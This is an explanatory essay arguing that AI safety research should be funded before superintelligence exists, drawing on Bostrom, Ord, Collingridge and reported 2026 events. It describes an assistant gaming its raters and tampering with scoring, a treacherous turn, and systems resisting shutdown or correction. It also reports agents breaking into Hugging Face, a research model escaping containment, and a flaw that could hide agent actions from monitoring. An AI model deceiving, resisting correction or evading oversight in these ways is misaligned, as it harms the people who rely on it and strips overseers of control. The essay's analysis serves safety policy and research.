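# The Case for Funding AI Safety Research Before Superintelligence Exists

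## The argument, its terms and its origin

Some AI researchers and philosophers expect people to build machines far more intelligent than themselves, and argue that work on making such machines safe should begin, and receive funding, well before the machines exist. Their argument combines a view about how long safety research takes with a view about who will pay for it if nobody makes a special effort.

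1. Before superintelligence exists, people can shape it and the conditions in which it arrives. Afterwards they may not be able to.
2. The research takes time and nobody knows the deadline, so some of it must start early.
3. People can learn useful things about such systems before the systems exist.
4. Commercial and military incentives will not supply enough of this research in time.
5. Research that funders pay for early lowers the risk on balance.

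Therefore governments and philanthropists should pay for this research ahead of demand.

Each premise rules out a different reason for withholding the money. If people could correct a superintelligence after switching it on, the research could wait until then. If the research were quick, researchers could do it just before the deadline. Early funding would produce only guesses if nobody could learn anything in advance, and it would be unnecessary if AI companies and armies were going to pay for the work anyway. It could even do harm by helping someone build the dangerous system sooner. All five premises are matters of degree, and the conclusion also requires an unstated premise, that the reduction in risk is worth more than whatever else the money could have bought.

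The case for early funding rests on weaker assumptions than the better-known argument that superintelligence will probably destroy humanity. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, summarize that older argument as follows: AI progress jumps suddenly to a superintelligent system with its own goals, almost any goal leads to catastrophe, and so building the system without great care ends in catastrophe. The case for early funding still holds if progress is gradual and the odds of disaster are modest. The most rigorous assessment that Burden and colleagues knew of put the chance of a catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and a reader who accepts a figure of that size can still accept all five premises.

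### Terms

The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as a system much better than the best human minds in practically every field. He deliberately left open how such a system would work. The phrase "practically every field" excludes a program that beats every chess player but can do nothing else, and also one that outdoes every mathematician but cannot manage a laboratory.

Capability research is meant to make AI systems able to do more. Safety research is meant to make them do what people intend and to keep their failures from becoming catastrophes. Alignment is the part of safety research concerned with what a system aims at, rather than what it is able or allowed to do. Burden and colleagues call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular person, an institution or humanity as a whole, so a system can be fully aligned with someone dangerous.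 Funding ahead of demand means paying for safety research before customers, regulators or armed forces would.

One research question, adapted from an example in the same history, shows how the two kinds of work differ. Developers train a text assistant by trial and error. The assistant produces answers, people score how helpful each one looks, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent. If Q is the real worth of an answer and E is the rater's error, the score is Q + E. Training pushes up the sum, so a point gained by fooling the rater counts as much as one gained by improving the answer. While the assistant knows less than the rater, fooling the rater is hard and most of the gain comes from raising Q. Once it knows much more, raising E may be easier. Burden and colleagues argue that a sufficiently advanced system would score best by tampering with the scoring process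 and preventing people from interfering. They infer this from the incentives that training creates, since they had no such system to observe.

A capability researcher working on this assistant wants higher scores from fewer ratings. A safety researcher wants to know how large E is, whether it grows as the assistant becomes more capable, and how people could detect it in answers they cannot check themselves. Much of this work is alignment research, because it concerns what training teaches the system to pursue. Work on preventing the assistant from accessing the records of its scores is also safety research, though it does not change the system's aims.

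If the safety researcher succeeds, raters learn to spot wrong answers that look right. The developer trains on the improved scores, and the assistant becomes more useful and sells better, so the safety research was partly capability research too. Ben Garfinkel, whose criticisms Burden and colleagues discuss, argues more generally that a system's grasp of what its operator intends is part of what people would ordinarily call its intelligence. Where safety work improves the product, companies have their own reason to pay for it, which weakens premise 4. The same work may also bring more powerful systems closer, which would weaken premise 5. Outside money is most clearly useful for questions such as how E behaves in systems far more capable than today's, because no customer has much use for the answer yet.

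### Doing more, doing it earlier, and slowing down

A call to "take AI safety seriously" can mean that society should do more safety research, do it earlier, or slow capability research down. For example, a funder might plan to pay for 1,000 researcher-years of safety work, spread evenly over ten years. Doubling the total would mean more research, while fitting the same 1,000 researcher-years into the first three years would mean earlier research. Spending the money instead on a campaign that delayed the strongest AI systems by five years would slow capability research without funding any safety research.

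Some people accept one of these claims and reject another. Someone who thinks that only nearly finished systems are worth studying may want a very large effort that starts late. Someone else may think that the present budget is about right but that funders are spending it too slowly. The first three premises of the numbered argument support earlier research, and the fourth supports a larger total. None of the premises is about slowing capability research, so the usual objection to slowing, that rivals will carry on regardless, does not refute the argument.

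Support for slowing down AI development is weak evidence for the funding argument. Slowing down had considerable support in late 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Common Dreams quoted the American congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, who wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. A person could agree with her and still think that safety research should wait, or could consider a ban hopeless and therefore think safety funding more urgent.

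Bostrom's principle of differential technological development links the speed of the two kinds of research. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He reasoned that a ban on a feasible and profitable technology will probably be violated, and that for some technologies a single violation could be fatal. People do, however, have some power over how fast different technologies develop and in what order they arrive. For instance, vaccines and sensors should come quickly and biological weapons as late as possible.

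If S is the date when adequate safety methods are ready and C is the date when someone first builds a superintelligence, the principle is that S should come before C. It covers the calls for earlier safety research, which brings S closer, and for slower capability research, which pushes C back. It covers the call for more safety research only to the extent that a larger effort finishes sooner. The two dates also make premise 5 more exact. A safety project makes things worse if it brings S one year closer but, by helping developers build stronger systems, brings C two years closer.

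The argument for early funding uses only the accelerating half of this principle. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, comes closer to the whole. In it, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, wrote that the limits can loosen as safety methods improve, and that a laboratory must show it has enough safeguards before it passes a threshold. That would put S before C one step at a time. Constantin also noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

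Critics have long called the principle vague in this way. After Bostrom restated it in 2014, Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, found it hard to disagree with but of little help in deciding which technologies to speed up or how. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, pointed to low-emission energy as a case in which the timing of a technology can limit a harm. To use the approach elsewhere, they wrote, it must be possible to anticipate what a technology will do and to change when it arrives. They concluded only that both are sometimes possible, and suggested that the approach could be useful in government research budgeting and philanthropy, among other areas. For AI safety, the first condition is harder to meet than the second because safety work is hard to separate from capability work.

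### Where the argument came from

People feared that machines would take over before anyone proposed doing something about it. Muehlhauser (2012), in the timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who in 1951 thought it probable that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and at some stage take control. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1959) described how this could happen, writing that an "explosion" would follow once a machine was able to design a better machine. He also offered the beginnings of a remedy, writing that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

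Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, became the standard reference. He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. That condition is close to premise 1, since the machine has to be docile from the start. But Good opened the paper with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he drew no conclusion in favour of waiting.

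The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000, had the same order of priorities. Its first mission was to build advanced AI that was also safe. It later stopped trying to hasten advanced AI and turned to the dangers, though Burden and colleagues could not determine when. By the time Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the institute's stated aim was to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. In 2012 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which set out a technical research agenda in 2014. Yudkowsky, who supports early safety research, has since said that he considers most of his work from before 2002 obsolete, which is some evidence that research done long before the technology it concerns exists can become outdated.

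Bostrom also wanted superintelligence soon at first. In *Existential Risks* he reasoned that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that an early superintelligence could help with other dangers, above all self-replicating nanotechnology. The same paper contains a forerunner of premise 4. It describes reducing such risks as a global public good, which benefits everyone no matter who pays for it, and recommends that all people share the cost.

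The argument reached universities and large donors in 2014 and 2015. Bostrom (2014) discussed it at book length in *Superintelligence*, remarking that humanity has one advantage, the first move. Brundage, reviewing the book for the journal *Futures*, thought that newspaper critics who dwelt on the limits of existing AI had missed the point that the problem is hard enough to justify serious research now, even if the systems are decades away. By then the entrepreneur Elon Musk had given $10 million for such research. Burden and colleagues suggest that the book's publicity may have helped the field grow, alongside the rapid progress of neural networks after 2012. That progress also gave researchers real systems to experiment on, whereas earlier work had been largely theoretical.

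Brundage also collected doubts that others held at the time. The economist Robin Hanson saw no way for one project to race ahead of the rest of the world, because he thought intelligence consists of many skills, with no single place to improve it. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, thought complexity might block progress in machine intelligence. Both doubts bear on premise 1, specifically on how suddenly people could lose control. Katja Grace, another researcher, found surprisingly little evidence that funding for a technology strongly affects how fast it advances. She raised this as a doubt about runaway AI progress, but it applies equally to funding for safety research, so it also challenges premise 5.

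### The systems of late 2026

Nobody has shown that a superintelligence exists, though in mathematics the leading systems now work at the limit of what people can follow. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which computers check mathematical reasoning. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge pointed the project towards a promising approach, that Claude then made advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics, and that no human yet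 fully understands the result. Elon Musk declared on 22 November that superintelligence had arrived, but El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* reported that he named no model and gave no specific evidence. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that cars still cannot drive themselves in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours of practice. One proof also does not show ability across practically every field. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, which wrongly lists the Riemann Hypothesis as unsolved, cites the International AI Safety Report 2026 as finding that current systems make basic errors in projects of many steps and generate false information. It adds that no AI system has yet developed its own successor without human help. Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving", and in Raj's report *Superintelligence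 is arriving* (2026) he attributes the remaining gaps to specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation, and no longer to raw intelligence. Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) reported that some experts think superintelligence may come as soon as 2027.

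## Acting before superintelligence exists, or correcting it afterwards

Premise 1 combines two of Bostrom's claims. The first is that humanity's one advantage is that it makes the first move. The second is that people will probably get only one chance, because an unfriendly superintelligence would stop them from replacing it or changing its preferences. The dispute is about the second claim, since hardly anyone disputes the first.

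Even Bostrom does not think every mistake is final. If builders give a system moderately wrong beliefs, evidence will probably correct most of them. A wrong rule for making decisions may be harder to repair. Bostrom's example is a system that gives in to blackmail. It might work out that a policy of never paying would have deterred blackmailers, but if it does so only after receiving a credible threat, it is too late to deter that threat. He therefore advises builders to aim for a design reliable enough to recognise its own faults, rather than an optimal one.

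Humanity gets no second chance after what Bostrom calls a malignant failure, which permanently destroys most of what humanity's future could have been worth, so there can be at most one. Projects can fail in harmless ways many times, for instance by running out of money.

The value of early research depends on how often people could repair a dangerous fault later. Suppose a superintelligence has a 20% chance of containing such a fault, and early research reduces this to 15%. If nobody can repair the fault, the research lowers the chance of disaster by five percentage points. If people can repair nine in ten such faults, the research lowers it by half a percentage point. In general, the reduction is (f₀ − f₁)(1 − q), where f₀ and f₁ are the chances of a fault without and with the research, and q is the chance of repairing it in time. Someone who thinks q is close to 1 can agree that early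 research would improve the first superintelligence and still see little reason to hurry.

### Why a later repair might fail

Some outcomes are irreversible, whatever happens to the AI system afterwards. Switching off a system does not revive the people it has killed. A system could cause such deaths without having aims of its own, because a murderer could use a sufficiently powerful one as a tool. A developer who publishes a model's numerical parameters also cannot recall them, because anyone may have kept a copy.

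A system may also resist correction. Bostrom reasons that a system with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if the system survives and its goal stays the same, so it has a reason to prevent people from shutting it down or altering it. This resistance may stay hidden for a long time. In what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, a system cooperates only as long as people can stop it. He imagines a system whose final goal is to make its sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can do this only by giving helpful answers and earning money. Once it is capable enough, implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain works better. Its goal has not changed, and early tests accurately recorded its behaviour at the time.

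Dependence on an AI system can block a repair even if no disaster has occurred and the system follows instructions. If hospitals, banks and power companies reorganise their work around the system and stop maintaining their older skills and equipment, a government may be unable to tolerate the disruption of switching it off. This usually makes a repair slow and expensive rather than impossible, so it lowers q less than resistance by a powerful system would.

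### What people can settle beforehand

Before builders switch on a superintelligence, they can change anything about its design and aims. Afterwards, they can still do so if they designed it to accept changes or if it cannot prevent them. Resistance from the system rules out correction only when the system is both powerful and badly designed, which is also when people would most want to correct it.

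Researchers can keep inventing tests after a superintelligent system arrives, but they may no longer be able to trust the results. Bostrom describes a project that ends with a careful trial in an isolated environment, where the system cooperates and, after some adjustments by the engineers, the results are as good as they could be. If the system can work out what its testers hope to see, these results can't distinguish a safe system from an unsafe one that is waiting for a chance to act differently. People would need tests that had already proved reliable on weaker systems, and even those might not work on the new one. Some of this difficulty may begin well before superintelligence. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits of the leading developers,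 says that oversight is already getting harder as models become more powerful.

A parliament can still pass a law after superintelligence arrives, as long as the system hasn't caused an irreversible catastrophe or gained the power to obstruct the government. But this gets harder with every year the system is in use, because more voters and companies come to depend on it and would lose from a restriction. Institutions also take time to build. An inspectorate, for example, needs legal powers, trained staff and some experience, and a government that founds one during an emergency will have none of these when it needs them.

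Once the first superintelligence exists, no one can change who built it. How much this matters depends on the size of the builder's lead. If the lead were large enough to let the builder dominate the world, which Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", the choice of builder would be irreversible. If several other groups could build similar systems within months, governments would have more chances to influence who controls the technology, but also more builders to supervise.

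### Collingridge's dilemma

The drawback of acting early is that people know the least about what they are trying to control. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes a 1980 description of this problem by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. He argued that people can control a technology in its early stages, but do not yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". In 1900, for example, a city council could have planned its streets around any form of transport, but had little idea what cars would do to the air. By 1960 it knew that cars polluted the air, but its suburbs depended on them.

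The dilemma supports acting early because control is easier then, and because controlling superintelligence later might be impossible, not just difficult and slow. It also counts against acting early, because people who don't yet know a technology's effects may forbid something harmless or write detailed rules for a kind of machine that nobody ends up building.

This second point is stronger against early laws than against early research. People have to obey a law even if legislators wrote it in ignorance and got it wrong. A grant made in ignorance may be wasted, but the research may also reduce that ignorance. Funders still face the dilemma when choosing between projects, since they may pay to study problems that the eventual system does not have.

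Collingridge looked for ways round the dilemma. Genus and Stirling list several, including keeping technical options open, making a technology's performance less sensitive to error, managing how entrenched it becomes and reducing the dogmatism of experts. He favoured corrigible technologies, in which people can find and fix mistakes. Many small units of production leave a society more room to change course than a few very large and specialised ones. Similar advice for AI would be to avoid making essential services rely on one system and to study designs that allow correction. Genus and Stirling also suggest that people can avoid big mistakes with an unfamiliar technology by drawing on what they know about similar decisions.

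His advice works best when mistakes are visible and people survive them, and Bostrom doubts that these conditions will hold. But the dilemma rests on assumptions that may not fit AI. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, identify three, about time, knowledge and who has the power to act, and question them all in light of how science and technology now develop. The assumption about time is doubtful for AI because developers release new generations of systems in quick succession, so people can observe the effects of one generation while they can still influence the next. However, they cannot be sure which generation will be the last one they can influence, and this uncertainty is a large part of the problem with superintelligence. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, notes that Collingridge stressed the order of events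 and left uncertainty implicit.

### Correcting AI as it fails

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people will have plenty of time. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people remained in charge. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent and reject scenarios in which AI suddenly takes off.

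Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on distinguishing between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products. Methods can improve suddenly, but products and adoption take longer because firms have to learn what works and reorganise themselves, and because errors in areas such as medicine can do serious harm. They examined about 50 uses of software for predicting people's behaviour or outcomes, such as the risk that someone will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also cite a study in which 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures predate the systems of late 2026, which, according to AP, independently solve complex, multi-step problems and write code for their own developers.

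Slow adoption leaves time for correction. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it takes the instruction literally, it may ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners will shut it down and redesign it. No organisation would give such a machine control of anything important, because a system has to perform reliably in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones. Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern among self-driving car companies. Waymo, which deployed its cars cautiously, had the best safety results and the most success. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

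They also describe social media, where this did not happen. People have blamed it for many harms, but researchers still dispute which ones the recommendation algorithms cause, and regulators have been slow to act. After a car crash, by contrast, investigators can usually trace the harm to a product and its maker. Correction works when someone can quickly establish what went wrong and who is responsible, as with the car companies. A superintelligence that gave subtly bad advice to millions of people might be more like social media.

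AI companies make a related argument for what OpenAI calls iterative deployment. A developer releases a series of systems, each somewhat stronger than the last, and learns from the failures of each before building the next. Meanwhile, users, regulators and other companies adapt. If developers worked in secret and released only one very powerful system, nobody outside would have had practice dealing with weaker ones. The argument depends on the steps between releases being small, and on failures becoming apparent after release but before they do lasting harm.

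Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Bostrom about how long people would have to correct a failing system. Let W be the time between the first failure that people recognise as serious and the moment when they can no longer correct the system, and let R be the time they need to respond. Correction works if R is shorter than W. Narayanan and Kapoor expect W to be long, perhaps decades. In the treacherous turn Bostrom describes, W is zero because the first recognisable failure comes when correction is already impossible. Bostrom also argues that controlling a superintelligence depends more on foresight and theory than on experience, since people cannot experience the crucial event until it is too late to use the lesson.

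The robot that steals paperclips does not settle this, since early trials would reveal its fault. The harder case is a system that passes every early trial and behaves differently once it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, and they treat it as an engineering problem. They argue that developers can examine the inside of a system, use other AI systems to detect deception, and rely on safeguards elsewhere, such as well-protected infrastructure. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a group that includes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, disputes their claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that controlling a system is enough even if its aims are wrong. Both sides agree that deception occurs, but they disagree about whether people's ability to detect it will keep up with the systems' ability to deceive.

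Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless want governments to spend more on research into AI risks. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, and explain the term with the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question. They think research could similarly show whether the assumptions behind an AI catastrophe hold. They would spend much of the new money on other questions, such as how criminals use AI. They also count research funding among the policies that help whichever view of AI is right. A person can therefore reject premise 1 and still support part of the conclusion, though with less urgency and a different list of projects.

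### Whether people would heed a warning

If W is longer than zero, people still have to use it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, doubt that they will. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare AI companies with NASA after the 1967 fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1. NASA's engineers understood every component of the spacecraft, so they could trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line and change the design. Six of the seven later missions that attempted a moon landing succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares write that when an AI system misbehaves, its developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what caused it.

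They expect most warnings to be unclear. Models had already cheated on tasks and deceived people in experiments, but only some of the time and often in artificial situations, and the public barely responded. Each further incident is then only slightly worse than one people have already got used to. They think a clear disaster would probably come from a system weaker than a superintelligence, because a superintelligence would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. If a terrorist used an AI model to make a biological weapon, for example, companies could blame bad users and say that the world needed stronger AI to defend itself.

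Yudkowsky and Soares also cite COVID-19 as evidence that a severe shock does not necessarily produce the right response. The pandemic killed millions of people, and experts could not rule out that it began with a laboratory accident. Yet research that makes viruses more dangerous continued largely without restriction in August 2025. The comparison is imperfect because the dispute over the virus's origin gave governments a reason not to act that they would not have after an AI failure with an obvious cause.

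Yudkowsky and Soares's example from 2001 is more useful for the question of early funding. After the attacks of 11 September, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to and the attacks gave them an opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that governments may respond to a minor AI disaster by restricting superintelligence, but only if people in those governments have prepared for it. They mostly want political preparation, since they favour halting frontier development. But the point also applies to research, because an official who has to act within a month will choose among the safety methods that already exist.

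Bostrom discusses an argument that treats this need for preparation as a reason to hurry capability research. It follows a pattern he found in the writings of Eric Drexler, an engineer who applied it to molecular nanotechnology. Suppose that a technology is very dangerous and that reducing the danger takes long and serious preparation. Society will prepare only once it takes the technology seriously, which will happen only once a large effort to build it is under way. The earlier that effort begins, the longer it takes to succeed, because it starts from a lower level of supporting technology. The argument concludes that people should start building the technology immediately, because that gives society the most years to prepare.

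A related argument holds that small catastrophes are welcome because they work like an inoculation. Bostrom endorses neither argument. He calls both second-guessing arguments, because people who use them treat others as irrational and try to provoke a better response than honest persuasion would produce. He thinks there may be a moral case against such tactics. The argument taken from Drexler also depends on the claim that serious preparation has to wait until broad sectors of society take an interest. Funding ahead of demand weakens that claim, since a few donors can pay researchers before most people are interested.

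### The failures of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then reviewed its models' activity more broadly. By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In September, one of its research models also gained limited internet access from an environment that was meant to contain it.

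These were warning shots, and OpenAI responded to the September incident within weeks by pausing the training of its most capable models, tightening security and barring internet access. It also had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October. For this kind of failure, R was less than a month inside the company, and the correction came before any catastrophe, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

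Other details fit their account less well. They think the risks of AI arise mainly in deployment, where an organisation can withhold trust until a system has proved reliable, but the September incident involved a research model still inside the company. It also came two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, so whatever OpenAI changed in the meantime had not prevented another containment failure. The measures that The Straits Times describes limit what the systems can access but do not change their goals. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but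 they had not verified the fixes.

American politicians were quick to propose measures but slow to adopt them. On 23 July, within days of the disclosure, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported a bill in the House of Representatives that would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Donald Trump, who has encouraged what he calls "self-policing" by the industry. The accord relies largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety. In October three Democratic senators introduced a bill on AI risk management and security (*AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*, PYMNTS, 2026). In November members of both parties formed a caucus to write safety legislation (*Lawmakers form bipartisan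 caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*, Wheatley, 2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills on frontier AI as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee the evaluation of advanced models, and would give the government power to block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft. More than four months after the first bill, Congress was still discussing how to regulate these systems. The White House had meanwhile given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

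A lack of public interest does not explain the delay. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll from the November elections in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 description of an indifferent public no longer holds. However, the poll combined AI and data centres in a single question, and voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres. Someone who objects to a data centre's use of electricity and water may have no view about superintelligence, so the warning about superintelligence may have strengthened a campaign about other concerns.

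The elections gave the Democrats control of Congress from January 2027, but Trump remains president, and according to AP he has resisted anything that could hinder the industry. Because of this divided government, Crowell & Moring consider the scope and timing of any new law uncertain. Ordinary rivalry in Congress may slow it further. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) mention reports that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees. Lau and colleagues think individual states may act sooner.

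It is also hard to tell how much of the political response the failures caused. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) links lawmakers' growing concern to the cyber incidents, but it also cites a report that senators from both parties were working on a safety bill mainly because a researcher had resigned from Anthropic. Some of the legislative work had begun before either event. Crowell & Moring cite a frontier AI safety bill that Republican Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. This agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares's view that people use a warning best when they have prepared for it.

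The year's events fit only part of the argument that Bostrom took from Drexler. As it predicts, most politicians began to prepare only once companies were building very powerful systems. But capability research had already been large for years by then, and its early start had not led to a long period of preparation. Few politicians took the danger seriously during those years, and public safety rules advanced little.

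Failures below superintelligence can show how quickly a company changes its procedures, whether outsiders can check the changes and how long a legislature takes. They give much weaker evidence about W, because people learn only from failures that leave them able to learn. OpenAI was able to stop its models in September, examine the environment they had run in and try again. Even a hundred such recoveries would not show what happens when a system is capable enough to prevent recovery. They would still help a government estimate how much time it needs. If a law takes at least five months from the first alarm, a government that expects a shorter warning has to write the law beforehand. Expertise also has to be in place beforehand. METR and Redwood were able to inspect OpenAI's safeguards in 2026 because both organisations already existed and had people who knew how to do it.

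## When a year of safety research is worth most

Premise 2 is that some safety research must start early, because it takes time and nobody knows the deadline. It does not specify which research or how early. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord asked how the value of a year's work on a threat to human survival depends on when someone does it. He found one effect that favours waiting and four that favour starting early, but most of those four are reasons to prepare for research rather than to do it.

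### Ord's five effects

The effect that favours waiting is nearsightedness, Ord's term for how poorly people judge which work on a distant problem will be useful. He imagines someone who thinks AI is the greatest threat to humanity and spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may later find that another threat was greater, that she worked on the wrong part of AI, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Nobody could blame her for not knowing this in advance, but she would have achieved more by waiting until she understood the problem better.

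Course setting means changing the direction of a whole effort. Suppose a movement is training specialists in one danger when it needs people who can move between several. Each year it continues, it trains more people too narrowly, so discovering the mistake in the second year helps more than discovering it in the twentieth.

Self-improvement is also more valuable when it happens early. A student who takes a degree at 20 can use it for 40 years, compared with perhaps 15 for one who takes it at 50. The same is true of an organisation that improves its management or lowers its risk of collapse.

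Growth means using work now to get more work later. Ord's simplest example is investing money at a few percent a year, which pays for about twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting people may do better, because recruits can recruit others. He thought one early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Over 30 years, that requires a high but plausible growth rate of about 17% a year. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, estimates that effective altruism, the movement Ord was addressing, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. But such growth levels off once the people who are easiest to persuade have joined, and growing too fast can change a movement's values or make it collapse.

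Serial depth is the number of research steps that must happen one after another, just as builders must finish the ninth floor of a skyscraper before starting the tenth. If safety depends on ten discoveries that each take two years and build on the one before, the research takes 20 years no matter how many people work on it.

Ord was less certain about serial depth than about the other effects. The business examples he knew of spanned a couple of years at most, and he couldn't say how far ahead of the danger the research would have to begin. This is a weak point in premise 2, because serial depth is the only one of his effects that directly favours early technical research. The case for that research would be much stronger if someone could show that alignment requires a long chain of discoveries.

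### Building capacity before doing the research

Ord cited a survey of 174 experts in which the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. He therefore assumed that most of the risk lay 25 to 35 years away. He concluded that people should spend the first decade of that time mainly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and do most of the research on specific dangers later. Money, political influence and trained people depend less on foresight because they can be redirected once the problem becomes clearer.

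He thought it quite plausible that direct research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of what the same research would be worth later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much. He gave no calculation for these judgements, but four problems could reduce the value of early direct research to a tenth. The early researcher may choose the wrong danger, choose the wrong approach, or do what others would have done anyway, and lacks tools that later researchers will have. If each problem halves the expected value of the work, only a sixteenth is left.

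A donor who followed Ord's advice in 2014 would have spent money early, but mostly on training people, founding organisations and studying which problems mattered, and less on trying to solve them.

He did allow exceptions. Some early research is necessary to find out whether a danger is credible and which parts deserve attention. Some can make a subject respectable, so that far more academics take it up. And a movement that never produces concrete results will struggle to raise money or keep its members. In all these cases, early research is valuable because it improves the direction or size of the later effort.

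The exceptions may cover a large share of technical research. One reader, replying to Ord in July 2014, argued for attracting researchers with interesting research, since talk about research attracts people who like to talk about it. The reader also thought that trying to solve a problem teaches people things they could not have worked out in the abstract, and that a brilliant AI researcher should not have to become a recruiter. If this is right, a funder can't separate capacity from research as neatly as Ord's categories suggest.

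Ord's advice also depends heavily on how many years are left before superintelligence. Suppose research loses a fixed percentage of its value for each year earlier it is done. If work done 30 years ahead keeps a tenth of its value, the loss is about 7% a year, so work done 12 years ahead keeps 40% and work done five years ahead keeps 68%. Recruiting also has less time to compound when the deadline is closer. If an hour of recruiting produces a hundred hours over 30 years, at the same rate it produces about six over 12 years and two over five. Someone who agrees with everything Ord wrote in 2014 but thinks superintelligence is five years away should put much more into direct research than he recommended.

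### Why extra work is worth more when the total is small

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt accepted Ord's effects but thought that uncertainty about when powerful AI will arrive called for more direct research. If it arrives in 50 years, many other people will have had time to work on its safety, but if it arrives in ten, the people already in the field will have done much of the work. A year of research now is therefore a larger share of the total if AI comes early, and it adds more if research has diminishing returns.

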